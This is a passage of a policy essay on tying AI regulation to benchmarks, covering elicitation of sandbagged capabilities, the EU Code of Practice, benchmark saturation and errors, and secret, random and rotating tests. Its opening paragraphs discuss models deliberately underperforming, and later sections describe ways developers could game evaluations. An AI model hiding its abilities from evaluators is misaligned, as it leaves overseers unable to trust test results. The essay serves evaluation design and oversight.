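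The examples also have to come from the right tasks. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it already performed at full ability didn't restore its performance on the tasks where it underperformed, and Greenblatt and colleagues found something similar. Testers would therefore need correct examples of the dangerous work itself, or something close to it. These may be hazardous to write, and if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of any human expert, nobody may be able to write them.

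Fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Its successes probably overstate how well it works, because researchers had hidden the capabilities themselves, behind a simple password. A model that underperformed for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock, as might one whose developer had set out to defeat fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test the latter case.

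### What the EU's code asks for

According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice requires tests to be scientifically rigorous, to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what a malicious user could achieve, and to fit the way people are expected to use the model. Under that wording, a developer whose own products keep the model's reasoning would find it hard to defend a test harness that discards it.

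"State of the art" has the advantage that it rises as methods improve, so a developer can't keep this year's token budget forever. But people can disagree about what qualifies. Before July 2026, a developer could have called ARC Prize's standard harness good practice, and few people would have objected. The comparison with malicious users depends on which users the developer has in mind, because a criminal with $500 can afford far fewer attempts than a government agency.

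The code also lets developers start with lighter tests and run more extensive ones depending on the results. This saves effort on models that are plainly harmless, but it makes the light test the one developers have most reason to run badly, because a low score may mean nobody runs the thorough one. OpenAI's framework has the same weakness, since the results of its automated tests help determine whether experts look further.

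Developers' own policies make similar promises with little detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer 75 percent for its approach to elicitation. That developer's framework mentions fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and teams of cooperating models, and bases the effort on the resources of likely attackers, but it doesn't specify those resources or how much computation goes into fine-tuning. The reports on finished models don't supply the missing details either, as Reed and colleagues found for chemical and biological tests, so outsiders mostly can't tell whether a low score followed a serious attempt at elicitation.

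### Do developers hold back?

Much of what developers do suggests that they are not trying to avoid their own triggers. They market their models on capability, and OpenAI launched Astra with a quotation from ARC Prize calling it the best model the organisation had ever tested. OpenAI has also placed models in its High class as a precaution. It announced that Astra might be Critical before it had confirmed this, whereas a company determined to avoid its own triggers would have waited for proof.

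The commercial motive protects the public best when the dangerous skill is close to one that customers pay for. A model that excels at programming but does poorly at hacking would raise questions, so its developer gains little from a weak hacking test. But few customers ask how well a model can troubleshoot work with a dangerous virus, and a low score there would not raise the same questions.

OpenAI also makes its classifications under a rule that it wrote and can revise, and classifying a model mainly requires it to add safeguards. Suppose leaving a dangerous model unclassified would eventually cost a developer 100 in lawsuits and lost customers, while classifying it would cost 10 and avoid that loss. The developer would then save money on average by classifying any model it thought had more than a 10 percent chance of being over the line. If a law added long delays that raised the cost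 of classifying to 60, that threshold would rise to 60 percent. Precautionary classifications would be the first to disappear, and the developer could drop them without lying.

I expect OpenAI's present caution would weaken under a law that tied regulation to benchmark results, though no Western law yet imposes burdens that would test this. Greenblatt and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions, as a precedent for a developer concealing what its models can do. One case of fraud can't show how common less blatant evasion would be.

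Penalties for missing a dangerous capability would have the opposite effect. In the example, an expected fine of 100 for leaving a dangerous model unclassified would bring the 60 percent back down to 30. The fine works only if the developer expects the regulator to find out, and a regulator that sees only a low score from a weak test probably won't.

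## Should a law name a benchmark or describe a capability?

A low score on a weak test frees a developer from a duty only if the law makes the score decisive. Legislators can define what triggers the duty by naming a test and a cut-off score, by describing the dangerous capability, or by using a proxy that is easier to measure and tends to go with the danger, such as the amount of computation used in training.

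### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, because drivers know its content before they set out. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to write, since somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to use, since the judge and everyone it covers have to work out what it means. A named test and a compute threshold are rules, while a described capability is a standard.

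Suppose, for illustration, that choosing and checking a test costs an agency 100, and applying it costs 1 per model. A description costs 20 to write and 9 per model to apply, because officials and developers argue about its meaning each time. The test is cheaper once the law covers more than ten models. But if the test has to be replaced every six months and covers only six models in that time, it costs 106 each half-year. The description costs 74 in the first half-year and 54 in each one after that. The case for a description is therefore stronger when progress is fast or there are few leading developers.

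Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. This is what a legislator wants from a speed limit, but it is only partly desirable for a benchmark, because a developer that knows exactly which score it needs can work on the score rather than on the capability it is meant to measure.

### One risk in three clauses

The clauses below are illustrative and deal with the same danger, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

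| Form | Clause | When the developer knows if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Named test | "A developer must apply the protections in Schedule 1 to any model that answers at least 60 percent of Virology Test A, version 1, correctly." | After running the test |
| Described capability | "A developer must apply the protections in Schedule 1 to any model that gives meaningful help to a novice in making a biological weapon." | Perhaps only when a regulator or court decides |
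| Proxy | "A developer must apply the protections in Schedule 1 to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations." | Before training starts |

A developer can comply with the named test on paper by allowing the model one attempt per question and no internet search, and reporting 57 percent, because the clause doesn't specify either condition. A legislator can close this gap by fixing the test procedure. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) recommends this for general benchmarks. For instance, its procedure gives the model no worked examples and averages most scores over three runs. The procedure is meant for comparing models with each other, so it doesn't require the best possible software around the model. That would make it too weak for the virology clause, because an attacker doesn't have to follow the same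 procedure.

A developer can comply with the description on paper by running a small trial. Suppose it gives ten novices the model and ten others only a search engine, and sets both groups a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. Five people succeed with the model and two without it. The success rate has more than doubled, but with so few people, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in three, so the developer can truthfully report "no statistically significant help". With 100 people in each group, the same rates would leave almost no doubt that the model helped.

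Judging what is "meaningful" also requires something to compare the model with. In a well-publicised 2023 study, students used chatbots to learn how one might cause a pandemic. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Today's models are far more capable, so this is poor evidence about present danger, but it shows how much the baseline matters. If every developer compared its model with what people can already get from rivals' models, each could claim to add little.

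The proxy clause is the simplest to satisfy on paper, because a developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. A developer could also train a small model on specialised biological data. Guha and colleagues cite a drug-discovery program, much smaller than a language model, that in under six hours produced 40,000 molecules that met the toxicity threshold its makers had chosen, including known chemical weapons. A compute threshold would miss such a program, but would cover a huge model whose developer had carefully excluded biological data from its training.

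### How fast named tests age

In July 2025 the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark, was about 5 percent. A legislator who wanted to identify exceptionally capable models might have set the threshold at 50 percent and expected it to last for years. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. The law would still have applied to Astra, but its threshold could not have distinguished Astra from a much stronger successor.

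The two scores also come from different problem sets. Tier 4 had 50 problems at its launch, and Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026 has 43, after a review addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A law that cited the original set would have required regulators to enforce a test with known mistakes, while one that cited the current version would have let a private organisation change legal duties by editing its problems. Suppose a model had solved 24 of the 50 problems, or 48 percent, and the correction only removed seven it had failed. The same model would then have scored 24 out of 43, or 56 percent, and crossed the threshold.

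The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives a model 500 real software problems to fix and runs automatic checks on each repair, but some of those checks were faulty. OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4 percent of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If those checks rejected every correct repair, a flawless programmer would score about 84 percent.

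Under a law with a trigger at 85 percent, even a very capable model could then never have reached that score without being trained on the expected answers. A weaker model that had been trained on them might have reached it, and OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The law would have stayed the same after OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, so developers would have kept running the test, and any developer that disliked its result could have cited the published audit in court.

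In July 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, after audits found faulty tasks in it too. A legislature that had switched to it on OpenAI's advice would have needed a second amendment within months. But OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so a regulator should be wary of dropping a test only because a developer has lost confidence in it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how benchmarks age. A test item's power to separate the best AI models is φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and φ is a function that peaks when θ and c are equal. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers can predict the item or train on it. As AI models improve, c rises past the difficulty of one item after another, so the test becomes less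 able to separate the best models even if nobody cheats. Leaks and drilling raise z and speed up this decline.

The model describes a test for ranking the best systems, but a law does not always need to rank them. If the danger begins when an AI model can guide a novice through growing a virus, the test needs questions at that level of difficulty, and they remain useful after every leading model can answer them. Once the test is saturated, the duty simply applies to every leading model, which may be right. Saturation does much more damage to a law that defines its target as the most advanced models, as the EU's does. Faulty questions and leaked answers harm both kinds of law.

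### Annex XIII and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act already combines the three forms to some extent. It classes a model as having systemic risk if the model reaches a described level of capability, and it presumes this when enough compute was used in training. The Commission can also designate a model individually, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the quality or size of the training data, the model's reach, and benchmarks and evaluations. The annex refers to benchmarks only in general terms and doesn't require a particular score. Under Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, the Commission should assess the criteria as a whole, so it could still designate a model with a low benchmark score.

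*Article 52*, the provision on procedure that the European Commission has published online, allows a provider to ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. The article also allows the Commission to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts, which are supplementary laws it adopts under powers given by the main Act. The Commission has a similar power over the thresholds and benchmarks in Article 51. It could therefore introduce a list of tests without asking the legislature to amend the Act.

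Under the preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A benchmark stops being a strong predictor once developers have trained their models specifically to score well on it, so the Commission would have a good argument for replacing it, even if its questions were still sound.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposals

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published several outside studies in October 2025 on how to classify models. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a basket of public benchmarks. They combine the scores with weights from principal component analysis, a statistical method that here finds the mix of scores on which models differ most. In an example with four benchmarks, the weights are:

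| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

The formula multiplies each result, written as a fraction of 1, by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The regulator picks a reference model on the border of the class, and that model's score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99. A hypothetical model with results of 70, 50, 60 and 90 percent would score 1.37 and be in the class.

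To save money, they also suggest testing in stages. In their example, a model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro is out of the class and needs no further tests. This makes gaming easier, because a developer would have to lower only one score instead of several. If the developer of the model above lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 70 to 64 percent, the formula would still give 1.21, well over the threshold, but nobody would calculate it.

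Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some developers to try to manipulate their scores. They would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would let the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator gets a much higher score with the same methods. They also argue that a low score would hurt a developer's reputation, though this argument is more convincing for general benchmarks than for a virology test.

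The study recommends revising the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and its own selection of benchmarks shows why. It included a sample of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI abandoned four months after the study came out. The study also acknowledged that HumanEval might already be saturated. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top three models score within one percentage point of the maximum. On a test with 43 problems, one mistake lowers the score by 2.3 percentage points, so all three models would need perfect scores. Under this rule, FrontierMath Tier 4 could have stayed on the list after Epoch AI had given up on it.

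Raising a threshold reduces safety. Because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, a model can leave the class when others overtake it. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this, but a model that could help someone make a weapon in January can still do so in July, even if more advanced models have been released since. A trigger for a specific danger should therefore be set at an absolute level of capability.

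Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, objects that general ability is an incomplete guide to danger, since a model less capable than the leading ones may still help with cyberattacks. He would combine the basket with safety benchmarks for particular harms, and have experts from several disciplines add and retire tests. Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes a trigger based on reach, the number of people who directly interact with a model. This could catch harms such as bias, which grow with use even if the model is not especially capable.

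The Centre published this as its authors' opinion, not the Commission's position. The 27 July 2026 version of Article 51 on the AI Act Service Desk still has the compute presumption and names no benchmark.

### Why a description is not enough

A law that describes a capability, such as "meaningful help to a novice," doesn't become outdated when a particular benchmark fails. A developer that knows its model is dangerous also can't use a score just below a threshold to avoid regulation.

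If a law describes a capability, someone still has to decide whether a model meets the description, and in practice this takes a test. If the law doesn't name one, the developer usually chooses it, because the developer has the model first and knows the most about it. It may even choose after seeing the results of several tests. So a description can sound stricter than a named test but leave the developer more freedom. The company policies of Anthropic and OpenAI largely work this way, since they describe thresholds in words and let the company choose the tests.

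Courts gradually remove that freedom when they apply an ordinary standard. After enough cases, drivers have a good idea of what counts as a reasonable speed. This process requires frequent disputes and harm that society can tolerate while courts settle the standard's meaning. Neither condition holds for biological weapons, where the first case may come only after a disaster.

Vague wording also burdens careful developers more than careless ones. A careful developer that can't tell where the line is may delay a harmless model or pay for protections it doesn't need, while a careless one interprets the same words in its own favor. A regulator that objects then has to win an argument about how to define "meaningful" as well as one about the facts. Guha and colleagues point out that there is no technical consensus on which standards should put the aims of AI law into practice, so each side could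 probably find a respectable expert to support its interpretation.

### A description with a revisable list

A mixed law puts the capability in the statute and leaves the tests to an agency. An illustrative version might read:

"A developer must apply the protections in Schedule 1 to any model that gives meaningful help to a novice in making a biological weapon. The agency must publish a list of tests and cut-off scores, and review the list at least every six months. If a model reaches the cut-off on a listed test, the agency must presume that the model gives such help unless the developer proves otherwise. A score below the cut-off is not proof that a model gives no such help."

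The last sentence matters most for gaming, because a developer gains much less from a half-hearted test that produces 57 percent if the agency can still rely on other evidence. The developer loses some certainty, and would reasonably ask for a way to get a decision before release.

The mixed form would have worked better in 2026. The agency could have removed SWE-bench Verified from its list within weeks of the audit, while the statutory duty stayed in force. FrontierMath is a harder case, because an agency that adopted it in July 2025 and revised its list only every six months would have had two reviews before Astra's result. The agency would therefore also need the power to act between reviews.

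A longer list of tests can flag more harmless models. If each of five tests wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models, and the errors are independent, about 23 percent of harmless models would reach the cut-off on at least one test. The developer's right to rebut the presumption limits the damage, but an agency with few staff would still spend much of its time on false alarms.

An agency that can revise the list of benchmarks can also weaken it. Esposito and Zhang show in their model that the more depends on a score, the more a company gains from influencing which questions count. The company could do this without falsifying anything, by persuading the agency to retire a test on which its model looks dangerous. The agency could make this harder by publishing its reasons for every change and running the old and new tests on the same models. If models that scored 60 percent on the old test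 score about 35 percent on the new one, everyone could see that a new cut-off of 50 percent would relax the rule.

Good replacements will also be expensive. Esposito and Zhang argue that questions hard enough for the best models need rare experts, and that private test-makers invest too little because most of the benefit goes to others. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits such experts, where the hardest quarter of tasks paid a wage premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter. This shows that difficult expert work is expensive, though most of these tasks probably didn't involve writing benchmarks.

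For some dangers the agency may have few tests to list. Vanschoren considers tests for offensive hacking fairly mature but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. For those last two, the agency would have to rely mainly on the law's description of the capability for now, and it would be wiser to keep the list short than to give legal force to a weak test because nothing better exists.

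## Do secret, random and rotating tests work?

An agency that publishes its list of tests tells developers what to prepare for. In the refusal example, it could keep the 1,000 requests secret so the developer can't train on them. The developer could still train on similar requests if it knew the subject and the format. The agency could also not announce which topics or languages it will draw, which gives the developer a reason to prepare for all of them. Or it could write new requests every month, so a leaked one soon stops being useful.

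Secrecy works only if someone other than the developer runs the test, because whoever runs it needs the questions. It also doesn't correct for half-hearted elicitation, because a model tested with weak tools will score low on hidden tasks too.

### When to announce the topics

Some educators defend teaching to the test by arguing that pupils who learn only the tested material at least learn something. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, works out when they are right by comparing exams with speed traps. Police can't watch every mile of road. If they announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep it secret, drivers slow down everywhere if the risk of a fine outweighs the gain from speeding, and nowhere if it doesn't.

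Suppose a safety law covers 20 topics and the regulator can test only 4. A developer loses 10 for each tested topic on which it is unprepared. If the regulator announces the 4 topics, the developer prepares for each one that costs less than 10 to prepare. If the regulator draws them at random and keeps them secret, each topic has a 1 in 5 chance of being tested, so the developer loses 2 on average for each one it skips. It will therefore prepare all 20 topics if each costs 1 to prepare, and none if each costs 3.

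Lazear concludes that schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test requires, because a weak incentive works only if it is concentrated. The regulator in the example could concentrate its incentive and still keep some secrecy. If it promised to draw the 4 topics from a published list of 13, skipping a topic would bring an average penalty of about 3.1, so the developer with costs of 3 would prepare all 13. The regulator could also raise the penalty or test more topics.

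Secret draws therefore suit work that takes little effort to extend, such as teaching a model to refuse in one more language. They are less suited to work that takes a lot of effort, unless the penalty is severe. A blocked release is probably severe enough for a leading developer, but a small fine is not.

### Hiding the weights

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a related form of secrecy, in which people know every measure but not how much each will count. It extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two competing tasks by assuming that only the person doing the tasks knows which one they find easier.

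Suppose a law uses two safety tests, and a developer has enough resources to score 10 points on the test it finds easier. Each point on the other test takes 10 percent more resources, so it could instead score about 4.8 on both (the numbers are again illustrative). If the regulator announces that each test counts for half, specialising earns 5 and balancing earns 4.8, so the developer specialises. Giving the harder test more weight doesn't solve this, because the regulator doesn't know which test a given developer finds harder. Ederer and colleagues prove that, in their model, no linear scheme announced in advance makes both types of developer (those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier) work on both tasks, even if the regulator lets each developer choose from a menu of schemes.

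Now suppose that, once the work is done, a coin toss decides which test counts. A developer that specialises earns either 10 or nothing, while one that balances earns 4.8 either way. A developer that cares only about its average earnings will still specialise, but one that dislikes risk enough will accept a slightly lower average to avoid the chance of earning nothing.

The benefit depends on that dislike of risk, the developer's private knowledge, and the regulator's need for balance between the tasks. If any of these is missing or too weak, Ederer and colleagues show that some published scheme does better, because the random one imposes risk for too little gain. Hidden weights do best when the developer finds one task only slightly easier than the other, or when it is very averse to risk and the measures contain little noise.

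Ederer and colleagues mention American law schools, which *U.S. News* ranked by a published formula. Schools enrolled fewer full-time students to raise their median admission scores, and created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. The magazine then signalled that it would no longer fully disclose its method. The case is good evidence that publishing weights encourages gaming, but it doesn't show that hiding them helped.

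An AI developer certainly knows more than a regulator about which safety work is cheap. The developer's attitude to risk is harder to judge, since a company with several products may treat an occasional fine as a cost of business. A coin toss would also be hard to defend in court if two equally safe models got different results. The regulator could reduce that unfairness by drawing the weights once for all developers, after they have submitted their models.

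### The evaluation game

Lazear's regulator can in principle test any topic, but a real one may have no test for some dangers and may not have thought of others. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a regulator can still reward work on those dangers.

In their game, an evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method of choosing tasks. The developer then chooses a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks and announces the score. The developer wants the highest expected score, while the evaluator wants the best average performance on all tasks that matter, weighted by their importance to society. Neither knows every task, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't, for example from its own private tests.

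If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to consider any others, because they can't affect the score. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator doesn't know every task, there are circumstances in which the developer's best choice is not the best one for society. The theorem doesn't establish how common these circumstances are. If the missing tasks require the same skills as the published ones, society may lose little.

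Random draws can do better because the developer has to guess what might be tested. Suppose a regulator has tests only in English and Hindi, although people also use the model in Swahili and Yoruba. If the regulator publishes the tests, the developer works on English and Hindi. If it says only that it will draw one language at random, and the developer considers all four equally likely, the developer works on all four, including the two that the regulator cannot test.

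The incentive in this example exists because the developer overestimates what the regulator can test. If it guessed correctly that the regulator had no tests in Swahili, keeping the tests secret would achieve nothing. Truong and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the loss to society, 4 × B × d. Here B is the largest possible difference between two models on any single task, and d is the share of weight that would have to move between tasks to make the developer's expectations match society's priorities.

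If society cares equally about the four languages, but the developer expects English with 40 percent probability, Hindi with 30, Swahili with 20 and Yoruba with 10, then d is 0.2 and the limit is 0.8B. This guarantee is weak because no loss can be larger than B. Once d reaches 0.25, the theorem guarantees nothing. A regulator that wants the developer's expectations to match society's needs should describe the whole domain in the law and draw test questions from every part of it at least occasionally.

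### What repeated rounds reveal

A score based on one random task is very noisy, so the evaluator has to draw several. But the more tasks it draws, the more the developer learns about the next round. In the model, the developer sees every task after it has been used, and its expectations are a weighted average of its original guess and what it has seen. If the evaluator draws k tasks per round from F possible tasks, the weight on what the developer has seen is kt/(kt + F) after t rounds. With 400 possible tasks and 10 drawn per round, that weight is 20 percent after 10 rounds and 50 percent after 40. With 2 drawn per round, it is still below 5 percent after 10 rounds.

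Writing new questions of the same kind doesn't stop the developer from learning which kinds of task appear and how often. China's monthly updates, for example, wouldn't change that pattern if each new question bank resembled the last.

Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can restore much of the incentive by repeatedly correcting the test's coverage. In each round, it finds a gap, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight towards tasks near that gap. What the developer learned earlier becomes outdated, and the original bias shrinks. With ρ at 0.1, about 35 percent of the bias is left after 10 rounds and 12 percent after 20. Some error remains because each correction concentrates on one gap.

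The evaluator might find gaps in the test by collecting users' reports of failures, reviewing which languages and skills the test covers, or checking whether models' rankings change when it uses different tasks. There are plenty of reports of bad medical advice, but a regulator can't wait for reports of failures involving biological weapons and has to rely on reviews.

### How many tasks to reveal

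Drawing more tasks reduces noise but reveals more. If σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores from one task to another, Truong and colleagues put the long-run loss at σ²/k for noise plus k/(ρF + k) for what the developer can exploit. Differentiating the sum with respect to k and setting the result to zero gives the best number of tasks:

k* = σρF / (√(ρF) − σ)

For example, with 400 possible tasks and a σ of 0.5, the largest value possible for scores between 0 and 1, a ρ of 0.1 makes ρF 40 and k* 20/(6.32 − 0.5), or about 3.4. A ρ of 0.2 raises k* to about 4.7. An evaluator that corrects its test faster can reveal more, because developers have less time to use what they learn. The formula has no solution if ρF is no greater than σ². The developer then learns the test anyway, so the evaluator may as well draw as many tasks as it can.

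| Tasks per round (ρ = 0.1) | Loss from noise | Loss from exploitation | Total | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 | 50 points |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 29 points |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.333 | 0.346 | 11 points |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.714 | 0.717 | 5 points |

The variation in the last column is a problem for a law, because no regulator could enforce a pass mark of 95 percent when the score varies by 29 points from one draw to the next. The formula weights noise and exploitation equally. That may suit a leaderboard, but a wrong decision about a release is expensive for the developer or dangerous for the public. A regulator should therefore draw many more tasks than k*.

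The regulator can limit the damage by testing on more tasks than it reveals. In the model, developers see every task used for the score. If the regulator scored 1,000 tasks and released only 3, the score would be much more precise than one based on those 3 alone, and the developer would learn little about the tasks, provided the other 997 stayed secret.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. They used 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks that need these skills in different proportions. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks, which covered four of the skills. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills, so improving one left less for the others.

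The developer's model stayed well short of the best result for society however many of the 90 tasks the evaluator published. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks of its own came close to that result, but one that knew of fewer skills fell short even with many samples. Over 200 rounds without correction, the gap between the developer's choice and society's interest kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With correction (ρ of 0.1 or 0.2), the gap rose at first and then shrank. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many public benchmarks.

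The formula for k* did less well. In one check it recommended about 10 tasks when the best number was 3, and in another it recommended about 12 when the best number was 34. Truong and colleagues note that in the second check a wide range of numbers worked almost equally well. Both checks also used a σ of about 1.41, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1, so they are weak evidence of how the formula would perform in a real test.

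A more basic limit is that the experiment used real questions but a simulated developer, which behaved as the theory assumes. Nobody has measured what real developers expect to find in a secret test, or how fast real evaluators correct their coverage. The one figure Truong and colleagues give suggests that evaluators correct it slowly. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers published hundreds a year.

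### Learning from the scores

Even if every question stays secret, each score reveals something about the answers. In machine-learning competitions, for example, contestants get the questions without the answers, submit their own as often as the rules allow, and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject can still beat chance by submitting many sets of random answers, reversing every set that scores below 50 percent, and then answering each question by majority vote among the sets. This works because, after the reversals, the sets are all slightly better than chance. The majority vote should score about 60 percent after 100 submissions and about 69 percent after 400.

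An AI developer can't do exactly this on a hidden test, because it never sees the questions. But it can submit version after version of its model and keep the changes that raise the score. Part of the gain will then be specific to those questions, as with the developer that tested 20 equally good versions.

Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions, limits how often people can submit, rounds the scores, and uses a separate part of the test for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a stricter leaderboard, which shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 80, the leaderboard shows 80 for a submission that scores 80.6 and, after rounding, 82 for one that scores 81.7. This stops contestants from using tiny differences in score to work out which changes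 happened to suit the test.

The Ladder's advantage over a Kaggle-style leaderboard grows with the number of submissions. As submissions rise from 10 to 1,000, the possible error of a Kaggle-style leaderboard grows tenfold, while Blum and Hardt's limit on the Ladder's error grows by less than half. But the limit is loose. With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, it still allows an error of more than 30 points. Halving the allowed error takes roughly eight times as many questions.

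The Ladder's real errors are probably much smaller. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, the Ladder showed only a small bias, while the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell quickly. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, because contestants had hardly fitted their entries to the test. Repeated submission is therefore a serious danger when somebody deliberately exploits it, but may be a minor one otherwise.

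A contestant with several accounts can bypass the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A regulator would have to count submissions by a developer's subsidiaries and partners as the developer's own.

Also in 2015, Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists proposed the reusable holdout, which suits a developer that has its own practice questions. The tester compares the model's score on the practice questions with its score on the hidden ones. If the scores are close, the tester confirms the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a set amount, the tester reports the hidden score with a little random noise. For a model with a practice score of 95, the tester would report 95 if the hidden score were 94,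 but something near 82 if it were 82. The tester can give only a fixed number of these noisy scores before it needs new questions.

For a release decision, the regulator could tell the developer only whether the model passed. Each result would reveal very little about the test, and a required wait between attempts would limit how many results the developer could collect. But a developer that fails needs to know what to fix, and every detail the regulator adds gives away more of the test.

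### Private tests in use

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark that discloses its topics and has one set of prompts for practice and another that stays hidden. MLCommons, a non-profit best known for measuring the speed of AI systems, runs it with the AI Verify Foundation. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, weapons of mass harm, self-harm, privacy and bad professional advice. Specialised language models judge the answers, and people check a small percentage of the verdicts.

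Developers can't memorise the hidden prompts, but they can read the definitions of the hazards and the rules for judging an answer. The first version used only single questions in American English. Developers therefore know the subjects and style of the prompts well enough to train on similar ones. The results are grades on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent", which reveal less than exact percentages would. Developers also get a more detailed breakdown by hazard, which helps them find faults but reveals some of what the grades hide.

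LiveBench updates its tasks every month from recent sources, according to Truong and colleagues. A model can't have learned the answers to questions about events after its training. The updates protect against leaked items for a while, but developers can still prepare for LiveBench's usual kinds of task unless those change too.

ARC Prize publishes some of its puzzles and holds others back. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, so called because the puzzles have to pass through the developers' servers, and keeps a fully private set for competition entries that run without an internet connection. The UK's AISI said in 2024 that it keeps the details of its methods confidential because revealing them would risk manipulation.

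### What secrecy costs

A developer can't contest a question it has never seen. OpenAI was able to find the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark was public. Secret tests are no more reliable than public ones. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems private, and it still had to deal with many errors when it revised the set in 2026. If a law had tied a duty to the original set, a developer could have been held to a wrong result with no way to prove it was wrong. The regulator could let developers appeal to an independent expert who sees the questions in confidence, and could publish questions once it stops using them.

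Secret tests hurt outsiders even more than developers, who at least know their own models. Researchers can't tell whether a secret test covers Swahili, whether its questions are good, or whether an agency has quietly made it easier. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. The regulator can publish the topics, the number of questions, the method of drawing them and a few examples while keeping the rest secret. This does little to weaken the test if the domain is broad, since developers should be preparing for all of it anyway.

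Replacing questions also makes it hard to compare years. If models scored 90 percent on average last year and 85 this year, they may be worse or the new questions may be harder. School examiners often deal with this by repeating some old questions, known as anchors, in the new test. But anchors have been in use longest, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If they have, new models will do better on them than on the other questions, and the examiner will conclude that the new questions are unusually hard and lower the pass mark. An agency revising its list could more safely run the old and new tests on the same models, using several old downloadable models that nobody has retrained. Their ability can't have changed, so any drop in their scores must come from harder questions or chance.

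Hosted testing is the most direct threat to secrecy. Most leading models run only on their developers' or a cloud provider's computers, so a tester has to send every question there. After a single run of the refusal test, the developer could have all 1,000 requests in its logs. It could also recognise the tester's account and apply stricter filters to it. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or use the questions, but the regulator would have trouble detecting a breach. Testing the model on a neutral party's computers would avoid these problems, though developers will be reluctant to hand over a copy that somebody might steal.

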